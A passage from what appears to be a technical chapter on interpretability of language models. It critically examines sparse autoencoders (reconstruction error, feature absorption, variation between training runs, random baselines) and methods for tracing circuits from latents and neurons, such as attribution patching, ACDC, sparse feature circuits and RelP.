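A researcher who reads only the latents misses whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Some of the reconstruction error is imprecision, as in the two-dimensional example, where the L1 penalty produced a strength of 0.9 instead of 1. Some of it comes from features that the dictionary lacks. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by adding latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, which they call stitching. Most of their dictionaries came from the residual stream of GPT-2 small and had between 768 and 98,304 latents.

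If adding a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one lowers the reconstruction error, the latent contributes information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had this information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Leask and colleagues found many latents of both kinds. Those with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller dictionary tended to lower the error.

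A low error doesn't guarantee that the dictionary has found the right features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions present at a time. Each autoencoder had 3,200 latents and was given the correct average number of active ones. When all directions were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example, found only 3. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of them, so the problem was solvable.

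In a second version, some directions were far more common than others, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. Rare features contribute little to the average error, so a dictionary is most likely to miss those.

Average loss can also hide a reconstruction's effect on the model's behaviour. Suppose that replacing an activation with its reconstruction raises the prediction loss by 3 on one token in a thousand and leaves it unchanged on the rest. The average loss rises by only 0.003, even though the model may have lost a whole ability. A researcher who studies one task should therefore measure the reconstruction's effect on that task's prompts.

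This measurement is also necessary for interpreting interventions. Suppose the logit difference on IOI sentences is 3.5 normally, 3.0 with the reconstruction in place, and 2.8 when the researcher also removes a latent. The latent is responsible for a fall of 0.2, and the reconstruction for the other 0.5. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that keeps the two apart by leaving the error in the activation:

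$$a' = a + \sum_i (f'_i - f_i)\, d_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of latent $i$ before the edit and $f'_i$ its strength afterwards. If no latent changes, neither does the activation. However, this edit does nothing to explain the error. If the information that drives a behaviour is in the error, changing the latents will have little effect, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use that information.

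### Splitting and absorption

Wider dictionaries often replace a general latent with several specific ones, as with the base64 latent that became three. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an example in Gemma-2-2B, where one latent responds to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L". They detect such splits by training a classifier on the single best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. A clear improvement from one latent to two suggests that the dictionary has split the feature. Splitting is often harmless because both latents are easy to recognise and a researcher can combine them.

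Absorption is harder to notice. A latent may seem to respond to every word that starts with E but stay silent on "Elephant", because a latent for that particular word also carries the information about its first letter. The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with E" and $c$ the direction for "elephant", both of length one and perpendicular to each other. The activation at "Elephant" is then $p + c$, and two different dictionaries can rebuild it perfectly:

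| Direction of the letter latent | Direction of the elephant latent | Strengths on "Elephant" | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | $c$ | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| $p$ | $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

On other words that start with E, the letter latent has a strength of 1 in both dictionaries. The second dictionary therefore has the same reconstruction error and a lower penalty. Its encoder can also produce the right strengths in one step. For the letter latent, the row $p - c$ gives 1 when only $p$ is present and 0 when $c$ is present too. A TopK autoencoder has no L1 penalty, but using one latent instead of two still leaves room for another.

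The arrangement works only if the specific feature never occurs without the general one. To reconstruct $c$ alone, the second dictionary would have to subtract $p$, which it can't do because strengths are never negative, so its squared error would be at least 0.5. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features and an autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, each got its own latent. When feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 did not activate if feature 1 was present, and the other latent's direction became a combination of the two features.

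They then found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B, using prompts that ask for the first letter of a word and a dictionary from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind. One of the dictionary's latents detects tokens that start with S quite well ($F_1 = 0.81$) but does not activate on "short". A latent for "short" in its various spellings activates instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with that of a linear probe for the letter S, about a fifth of the letter latent's. But the "short" latent activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the residual stream.

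Ablating the "short" latent had a far larger effect on the model's preference for S than ablating any other latent. The effect almost disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the latent and repeated the ablation. The model was therefore using the letter information in this latent. Someone who watched only the letter latent would have thought that information was absent.

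To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues look for tokens that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of the letter latents. They count such a token as a case of absorption if ablating one latent has a much larger effect than ablating any other and that latent's direction is slightly aligned with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe correctly identifies as starting with the letter. Wider and sparser dictionaries had higher rates, and absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested, including ones they trained on models from Meta and Alibaba.

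The rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the letter information or the letter latent is only weakly active. It also can't measure absorption after layer 17 of Gemma's 26 layers, because attention has by then copied the letter to the final position. A more basic limit is that the test needs a probe for a known concept, and a researcher who found a latent by browsing has no list of the cases it should respond to. A mismatch between the latent's encoder row and its dictionary direction, like the one between $p - c$ and $p$ above, may be a clue to absorption, but closely related latents can produce the same mismatch without it.

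Small changes in wording can also deactivate latents. In a TopK autoencoder, a slight change in the scores can push a latent out of the top $K$. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a latent that is active on a text remains active on a paraphrase. They used GPT-2 and looked separately at fairly rare latents, active on 0.5% to 5% of activations. As $K$ rose from 32 to 128, the share that remained active fell from 64.5% to 49.7%, although reconstruction improved. The dictionary's width made little difference.

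When the text was paraphrased, latents closest to the cut-off became inactive in 94.1% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. Huang and colleagues added a training objective that keeps active latents ranked above their competitors on the paraphrase, which raised the share of rare latents that stayed active by 8.83 percentage points. Some of the remaining losses may be correct, since a latent for a particular word should become inactive when the paraphrase replaces that word.

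### Different runs find different latents

Leask and colleagues explain why dictionaries of different widths may not converge on a single correct list of features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each property, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger one can have nine latents, one for each combination, and represent it with one. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular, this lowers the total strength from 2 to 1.41, as in the elephant example. The larger dictionary is sparser, but its latents are no closer to the model's six properties.

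Leask and colleagues tested whether real latents are combinations of this kind by training a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. The second autoencoder split many of these directions into parts with recognisable meanings. For instance, it split a latent for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany", "famous person" and other parts. Finding an Einstein latent is poor evidence that the model has an indivisible Einstein feature. Leask and colleagues doubt that training larger dictionaries will produce a definitive list of features, and recommend trying several dictionary sizes for a given task.

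Even at the same width, the features an autoencoder learns depend on its random initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed for these weights, keeping the model, the data and the data order the same. They paired the latents of two dictionaries to maximize their average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder row and matching by dictionary direction gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

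In Pythia 160M, a small research model, dictionaries shared 42% of their 32,768 latents. In Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of about 131,000 latents shared only 30%. Even when nine dictionaries were trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The overlap was smaller for wider dictionaries and for those with more active latents per token. It increased with longer training and was larger with a ReLU and an L1 penalty than with TopK.

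Latents without a counterpart in another training run were harder to describe on average, but some had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run can therefore miss interpretable latents that another would find, so failing to find a feature is even weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

A second dictionary may hold the same information even if a latent has no counterpart in it. Two dictionaries may cover the same plane with different pairs of directions and rebuild the activations about equally well. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by training 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The average is much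 higher than in the previous study, but Gerasimov and colleagues used dictionaries with only 16,384 latents and compared only the dictionary directions.

Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to allow for the unstable latents' lower activity. The unstable latents often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Their directions also occupied a similar region of activation space in each run, which supports the idea that the runs divide up shared information differently. But the region's effective dimensionality was about 60% of the residual stream's, and agreement on such a large region reveals much less about a model than agreement on individual directions.

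Researchers can also train dictionaries to be more consistent across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues list several ways to do this, such as tying dictionary directions to typical data points or ordering the latents so that the first few must already give a reasonable reconstruction. They collected latents from many runs, started a new dictionary from the ones that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. The new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as a normal one and contained far fewer unstable latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who cite work by Song and colleagues on consistency across runs, caution that a latent's reappearance does not confirm its meaning. For example, absorption may well recur in every run because it lowers the training loss.

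Two latents with similar directions may also have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends ablating both latents in a matched pair and comparing the results. In the image model DINOv2, more pairs passed this test at layer 11 than at layer 6. An explanation that depends on one latent is more credible if a counterpart from another run has the same effect.

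### Partly random dictionaries and untrained models

A good score is evidence of learned features only if a dictionary without them would score worse. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B by fixing or restricting parts of the autoencoder during training. One version fixed the dictionary's directions at random values and trained only the encoder. Another fixed the encoder's rows at random values. The third let the directions move, but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

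The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The fixed directions are random but have the same covariance as real activations. Probing means detecting a concept, such as the topic of a news story, from the best one or five latents. Editing means changing one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without changing others.

| Score | Fully trained | Directions near random start | Fixed random directions | Fixed random encoder |
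|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

Automatic descriptions of the latents were also nearly as accurate for the third version as for the fully trained one (0.88 and 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that partly random dictionaries match trained ones is too strong for some of the comparisons. Across the models and layers with repeated runs, the trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for editing. With a fixed random encoder, only about 30% of the latents had descriptions that scored above 0.7.

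The best-performing version is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 along a feature it has learned. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a component of about 0.02 along that feature. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces the possible learned component to about 0.31. Editing then scored 0.681 and probing 0.637, so letting the directions change only slightly was enough for scores close to those of the trained dictionary.

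Latents might still be meaningful in groups, even if individual directions are not. Korznikov and colleagues reply that this would undermine the main uses of a dictionary, because researchers name and edit latents one at a time. They also point to probing with five latents, where the best partly random version scored only 3.0% to 7.9% lower than the trained one. However, five latents are a limited test of group structure, and the gap in the table is wider for five latents than for one. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

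Another way to test a score is to randomise the language model instead of the autoencoder. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with untrained ones and with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, even when the token was repeated.

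A language model then described the latents, and a judge used each description to decide whether marked tokens in a text activated the latent. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored relatively low. Explained variance and the similarity between activations and their reconstructions also often did not distinguish trained from randomised models.

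A random network still computes the same vector for the same token in the same context, so its activations preserve much of the structure of the text. A latent that responds only to "lion" is easy to describe correctly, whether or not the model has learned anything about lions. Heap and colleagues therefore also used the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens to measure how many different tokens it responds to. This entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as expected if the features became more abstract. It stayed lower in the randomised models, where latents responded mainly to one or a few tokens.

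Heap and colleagues accept that a random network performs a simple computation and that its latents may describe this computation correctly. Their result doesn't show how many of a trained model's latents reflect what the model has learned, but it does show that a high average score for descriptions can't measure this. Researchers should therefore report the score for a randomised model alongside the trained model's score.

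### Names that fit more than one latent

An accurate description of one latent may also fit others. "Base64 text" fits all three base64 latents that Bricken and colleagues found, and it would score well for each of them against random text. A researcher relying on this description would miss the difference between the latent for digits and the one for encoded text. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite McCann's test for these descriptive collisions, which checks whether a description also fits unrelated latents. The same check is useful for similar latents. If "base64 text" predicts activity equally well on the texts that most strongly activate each of the three latents, the description needs to be more specific.

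Generic descriptions are especially common for unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found the word "substring" in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11.3% for stable ones. A dictionary can contain many latents that respond to parts of words, so "substring" describes the kind of pattern but doesn't distinguish one such latent from another.

A description can also cover only one of a latent's meanings. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a latent that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on only 0.01% of tokens. If a random sample contained neither, the description "mentions of Socrates" would pass the test despite omitting Los Angeles. Even texts that activate the latent reveal its second meaning only if they cover different contexts.

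Zhang and Wang also object to giving every latent equal weight when scoring a dictionary. In the dictionaries they examined, the ten most frequently active latents supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and over 30% in some dictionaries. The latents with the largest shares were harder to describe and more often had near-duplicates. A random sample, such as the 200 latents that Korznikov and colleagues scored for each dictionary, will contain few of them. A researcher who wants to explain a particular output should check the names of the latents that contribute most to it, whatever the dictionary's average score.

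### Comparisons with simpler supervised methods

Simpler methods did better in the large comparisons by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues (AxBench) for concepts the researcher already knows. Absorption is plausibly part of the reason. In the first-letter task, a linear probe can use the S direction wherever it occurs, including on "short", while the best single latent misses that word. None of the Gemma Scope dictionaries that Chanin and colleagues tested had letter latents as accurate as the probes. In dictionaries with few active latents, the letter latents tended to miss tokens that start with their letter, and in those with many, they tended to respond to tokens that don't.

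The choice of baseline also matters. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a positive result by Gallifant and colleagues, whose classifiers did better with latents from Gemma models than with the activation at the last token. A dictionary that gathers information from the whole text has an advantage over a method that uses only one position. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared pooled latents with a probe that could also draw on all positions, the dictionary's apparent advantage shrank. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that both studies examined pooling, so pooling doesn't fully explain why their results differ. A fair comparison would use the same model, texts, labels and token positions for both methods.

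A simple alternative for steering, which means changing activations to influence what a model writes, is the difference in means. The researcher subtracts the average activation on one set of texts from the average on another and adds the result to the model's activations as it runs. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a test of this method on the CLaS-Bench benchmark, where it was used to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. The method scored 84.5 with ordinary activations and 42.3 with dictionary latents. But the two versions intervened at different layers, 20 and 25, so the dictionary may not explain the whole difference.

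Some later results are more favourable. In 2026, Kim and colleagues removed latents associated with particular languages from the embeddings of a multilingual search model, which made the model better at matching texts by meaning across languages. Latents can be useful for this purpose even if they don't correspond to units of the model's own computation.

SAEBench, a widely used benchmark, combines eight measures of reconstruction, concept detection, interpretability and the separation of different concepts. Korznikov and colleagues took their probing and editing tests from it, so a dictionary with random directions or a random encoder can do fairly well on parts of SAEBench. A high SAEBench score is more informative if the researcher also reports the scores of a partly random dictionary and, where labels exist, a supervised probe.

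## Intervening on learned features and building circuits from them

Researchers can also patch latents instead of heads or layers. The dictionary then supplies the units, and the intervention shows whether they affect the behaviour.

### Changing one latent

To test a latent, the researcher changes its strength and leaves the reconstruction error in place, so the activation $a$ becomes $a' = a + D(f' - f)$. The columns $d_i$ of $D$ are the dictionary's directions, and $f$ and $f'$ contain the latents' strengths before and after the edit. Setting latent $i$ to zero therefore subtracts $f_i d_i$ from the activation.

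Dropping a dictionary's reconstruction error can do more damage than the error's size suggests. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries for every layer of Pythia-70M, a small six-layer research model. One dictionary for the residual stream explained 96% of the variance, but replacing the activation with its reconstruction still raised the model's prediction loss by 0.55. A researcher could cancel out this damage by using the reconstruction in both the baseline and edited runs, but the latent may have a different effect in the damaged model than in the original.

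In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted latents that respond to one word and its variants, on a large scale. They studied these latents because the expected effect is fairly clear. Deleting a latent for "lion", for example, should lower the logit of "lion". They chose latents whose dictionary direction is close to one token's embedding and clearly farther from every other token's. As a control, they deleted random latents of similar strength from the same dictionary.

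Across seven combinations of model and dictionary, deleting single-token latents lowered their tokens' logits significantly more than deleting the controls did in 178 of 208 layers. The way the latents were selected makes this result more likely, because a direction that resembles a token's embedding may also raise that token's logit. But the difference remained significant in eight of the nine cases checked with controls that resembled an embedding equally closely.

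Most effects were small. Ordinary nouns made up about half of the latents, and deleting a noun's latent lowered that noun's logit by 0.063 on average, which reduces its odds relative to any other token by about 6%. For numbers, the average drop was 0.522, which reduces the odds by about 41%. The effect on the output also grew with depth. In Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope dictionaries, it averaged 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. Deletions in early layers mainly disrupted later layers.

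"Causally necessary" is a strong description of these results. Cho and colleagues measured a token's logit wherever its latent was active, often just after the token itself. A model seldom has to predict the same word twice in a row, so the test shows that the latent affects the output, but not that it is necessary for a task.

The results also depend on the dictionary. After each deletion, Cho and colleagues applied the unembedding to the edited activation and checked whether the token's rank stayed within twice its original value. The rank stayed within that limit for 62–71% of latents with Gemma Scope dictionaries on the Gemma 2 models, and for 96–98% with Llama Scope, a similar public collection. This suggests that in the layers Llama Scope covers, other directions carry much of the same information as the deleted latent. However, they tested Llama Scope only on two 8-billion-parameter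 models from outside the Gemma family, so the models may account for some of the difference. A cleaner comparison used 627 pairs of latents, with both latents in a pair representing the same token in the same Gemma model. Deleting the latent from a BatchTopK dictionary disrupted later layers more than deleting its Gemma Scope counterpart. A researcher who switches dictionaries therefore has to repeat the intervention.

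### Estimating patch effects from gradients

Patching latents one at a time requires a separate run of the model for each, and thousands may differ between two prompts. Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. Let $x$ be a latent's strength on the original prompt, $x^*$ its strength on the contrasting prompt, and $\Delta(x)$ the logit difference as a function of this strength. The Taylor expansion around $x$ is

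$$\Delta(x^*) = \Delta(x) + (x^* - x)\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial x} + \tfrac{1}{2}(x^* - x)^2\frac{\partial^2 \Delta}{\partial x^2} + \dots$$

Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term:

$$\text{effect of the patch} = \Delta(x^*) - \Delta(x) \approx (x^* - x)\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial x}.$$

Changing latent $i$ moves the activation along $d_i$, so the slope is $\nabla_a \Delta \cdot d_i$. A single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients, gives $\nabla_a \Delta$ for every layer and token position. The researcher also needs the latents' strengths on both prompts, so estimating the effect of every latent takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass.

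The estimate is good if $\Delta$ is close to a straight line between $x$ and $x^*$. Suppose that a latent's strength determines how a later head divides its attention between "Mary" and "John". The softmax gives "Mary" a share of $1/(1 + e^{-x})$ and "John" the rest, and the head contributes twice the difference between the two shares to $\Delta$. Setting the latent to zero then has these effects:

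| Original strength | Attention to "Mary" | True change in $\Delta$ | Slope at the original strength | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | −0.92 | 0.79 | −0.79 |
| 4 | 98% | −1.93 | 0.07 | −0.28 |

In the second row, the head already attends almost entirely to "Mary", so a small change in the latent makes hardly any difference. Because of this saturation, the estimate is only about a seventh of the true effect. For the reverse patch, from 0 to 4, the slope at 0 is 1, so the estimate is 4, about twice the true effect.

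Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at $N$ points between the two strengths:

$$\text{effect of the patch} \approx (x^* - x)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial x}\bigg|_{x_k}.$$

In the second row, the slopes at strengths of 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 are 0.11, 0.28, 0.60 and 0.94. Their average is 0.4825, and multiplying it by −4 gives −1.93, which matches the true effect.

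Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with real patches on 30 prompts. Attribution patching was accurate for most latents but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients with ten points were much more accurate there but required more computation, because the gradients must be calculated separately for each point and for each layer that depends on an earlier one.

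Both methods estimate the effect of patching one latent while the others respond normally. If two latents are redundant, like the inputs to an OR gate, patching either one alone has no effect, so even a perfect estimate will be zero.

### Automated search over components

Researchers first used such estimates to automate the search for circuits of heads and MLPs. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues published ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which roughly automates the path patching that Wang and colleagues did by hand. It starts with all the connections between components and works backwards from the output, replacing what each connection carries with what it carries on the contrasting prompt. If this changes the model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection. The remaining connections form the circuit.

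ACDC has to run the model for every connection it tests. Later that year, Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects instead. If the sender's output is $u$ on the original prompt and $u^*$ on the contrasting one, and $v$ is the receiver's input, the estimated effect of the connection is

$$(u^* - u) \cdot \nabla_v \Delta.$$

The algorithm scores every connection using two forward passes and one backward pass, then keeps the connections with the largest effects. Syed and colleagues reported that it outperformed ACDC.

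Both algorithms can miss redundant connections. If two connections carry the same information, ACDC may remove the first because the second compensates for it. It then keeps the second because nothing is left to compensate for its removal, so the final circuit contains only half of the mechanism. Edge attribution patching may give both connections low scores and miss them both.

A person still chooses the behaviour, the prompts, the metric and the threshold. The search returns only a list of connections. To identify name mover heads, Wang and colleagues had to look at attention patterns and test which names the heads copied, and neither algorithm does this.

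### Circuits of latents

Marks and colleagues applied the same kind of search to latents. They trained dictionaries for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in each layer of Pythia-70M, with 64 latents for every dimension of the activation. They treated each latent at each token position as a node in the model's computation. Each reconstruction error was also a node, so the nodes together still added up to the original model. The algorithm then works as follows:

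1. Run the model on both prompts and record the value of every node.
2. Estimate each node's effect with integrated gradients, average it over many pairs of prompts, and keep the nodes whose effect exceeds a threshold.
3. Estimate the effect of each connection between the remaining nodes, and keep those above a second threshold.

For a connection from latent $u$ to latent $v$, the estimate multiplies three numbers:

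$$\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial v}\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial u}\,(u^* - u).$$

Suppose $u$ falls by 2 between the prompts, each unit of $u$ raises $v$ by 0.5, and each unit of $v$ raises $\Delta$ by 0.3. The estimated effect is −2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.3. For a connection between the residual stream at one layer and the next, Marks and colleagues subtract the part that passes through the attention and MLP nodes in between, because other connections already include it.

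They tested the method on subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and the contrasting prompt is "The parent". In harder versions, another noun stands between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". They measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance with every node set to its average value.

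Circuits built from latents reproduced more than half of the model's performance on average with fewer than 100 nodes, while circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 to reach half. Ablating a few nodes in the latent circuits also eliminated the model's ability to do the task, while achieving this with neurons required ablating hundreds. But some nodes in the latent circuits are reconstruction errors, each of which is a whole vector rather than a single number. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair to neurons, so they also tested the circuits without these nodes. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. In every test of faithfulness, Marks and colleagues also left the first two layers intact, because latents there mostly respond to specific words, which may not recur in the test prompts.

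They examined one such circuit, for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like". Some latents detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase and help carry the subject's number to the end of that clause or phrase. The circuit for prepositional phrases, as in "near the cars", shared more than 85% of its latents with this one. Patching heads would not have shown so directly that the model processes the two constructions alike.

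However, the readable circuit is much less faithful than the large ones. To keep it manageable, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until only 86 nodes were left, which gave a faithfulness of 0.21. The account of the two routes may be correct, but it covers only about a fifth of the model's performance.

Marks and colleagues also removed the need to choose a behaviour by grouping passages of ordinary text according to the model's internal activity or gradients, then finding a circuit for each group. This produced thousands of circuits. In one group, the model continues numbered sequences, and its circuit combines latents that increase a number by one with induction latents that respond to patterns such as "A3 … A". Another group, in which the next word is "to", contains two mechanisms. One responds to words that "to" can follow directly, as in "excited to", and the other responds to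 an object between the verb and "to", as in "asked us to". The researchers say that evaluating such groups and circuits is an open problem, so these examples are untested hypotheses.

### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

A more practical test of a circuit is to use it to correct a model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to distinguish the biographies of professors from those of nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could learn either profession or gender. On a balanced set of biographies, its predictions matched gender far more often than profession.

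They then found a circuit for the classifier's predictions on the original training data. It contained 67 latents. They read the texts that activated each latent, checked which tokens it promoted, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, such as one for feminine words in biographies of women. They deleted these latents and kept the rest, including one for words related to nursing.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy in the worst group |
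|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents deleted | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 latents deleted, then retrained on the same data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons ablated | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy among male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A classifier that ignores gender would match it 50% of the time. The edited and retrained classifier came close to the one trained on balanced data, even though it never used balanced labels. The neurons did worse, even though Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to choose them. They did this because they could not tell from reading the texts what most neurons responded to.

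This is some of the best evidence that readable latents are useful. A person could judge from the latents' meanings which ones the classifier should ignore, without writing prompts that contrast gender and profession. But the researchers had planted the unwanted cue themselves, so a stricter test would use judges who do not know what it is. Those judges might not recognise a less familiar cue as irrelevant.

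### The same task with neurons

Marks and colleagues counted any coordinate of an attention output, an MLP output or the residual stream as a neuron, which put neuron circuits at a disadvantage in these comparisons. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for the same agreement tasks, partly because they used the MLP's actual neurons.

Their importance-scoring method, RelP, also helped. RelP runs the model normally, but in the backward pass it treats certain quantities as constants, including attention weights and normalisation denominators. Llama's MLPs use the function $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, and RelP treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant too.

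This can prevent errors from a misleading slope. At $x = -1.28$, the function reaches its minimum of −0.28, so its slope is zero. Ordinary attribution patching therefore estimates that changing $x$ to 0 has no effect, although the output rises by 0.28. RelP multiplies the change in $x$ by $\sigma(-1.28) = 0.22$, which gives the correct increase. It also needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in the same experiments.

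RelP helped neurons more than latents. It slightly improved circuits built from MLP latents but not those built from residual-stream latents. The dictionaries came from Llama Scope, so a weakness in that collection could have favoured the neurons, but Arora and colleagues report further support from two Gemma models with Gemma Scope dictionaries. Neurons also need no additional training and leave no reconstruction error.

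Small circuits are useful only if people can understand the units in them. Arora and colleagues tested this on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which the chat version of the model could answer by first identifying Texas and then its capital, Austin. They found 257 important neurons, selected 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions, and sorted those into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name capitals of other states.

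Adjusting just one neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most of the 50 questions. Such results weaken the claim that researchers need a dictionary to find interpretable steps. They do not show that neurons are generally as easy to understand as latents, because the selection left out 234 of the 257 neurons. In the study by Marks and colleagues, machine-learning researchers rated random latents 52.8 out of 100 for interpretability on average, compared with 32.6 for random neurons. But those ratings used the broader definition of a neuron, so they don't settle the question either.

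### A failed attempt on GPT-2 small

An accurate circuit may still explain little. In a post on the forum LessWrong, David described a project that used the algorithm from *Sparse Feature Circuits* to explain individual predictions by GPT-2 small. He argued that if a circuit explains a prediction, its last and most important latent should at least match the predicted token. He checked this on five prompts:

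| Prompt | Most likely next token | Tokens promoted by the top latent |
|---|---|---|
| "Copyright (C" | ")" (82%) | Closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| "The biggest name in basketball is Michael" | "Jordan" (81%) | Surnames of various people called Michael |
| "Make America Great" | "Again" (95%) | Capitalised transition words |
| "To be or not to be, that is the" | "question" (6%) | "Question" |
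| "Good morning starshine, the Earth says" | "hello" (9%) | Code |

By his count, only the latents for the closing parenthesis and for "question" matched. He then looked at the three latents that most strongly affected each one. In both cases, two had no clear meaning and the third responded to casual exclamations. Some of these latents appeared in both circuits, so they could hardly explain why the model predicted a parenthesis in one case and "question" in the other.

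Five prompts are too few to estimate how often the method fails, and the criterion is debatable. A latent for surnames that follow "Michael" is at least relevant to "Jordan", and several weaker latents might together select the right surname. David also analysed each prompt without a contrasting one, so the circuits can include latents that are important for almost any text, which a suitable contrast would have removed. Even so, the upstream latents show that an algorithm can identify many influential latents without making the computation understandable.

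David concluded that dictionaries trained separately at each point in the model are too local, and that circuits need units that span several layers. He based this on newer work at Anthropic that used such units to give a detailed account of addition. But that work also used different models and methods, so we can't tell which difference explains its success.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built this newer method on transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input. With ordinary autoencoders, it is hard to say how a latent before an MLP affects one after it. A latent is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda), so the effect can change from one prompt to the next. A transcoder replaces the neurons with latents, so the direct connection between two latents through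 the residual stream is a fixed number, the dot product of one latent's dictionary direction and the other's encoder row.

Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders. Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer, but it can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

$$f^{(i)} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_e^{(i)} r^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat m^{(i)} = \sum_{j \le i} W_d^{(j \to i)} f^{(j)}.$$

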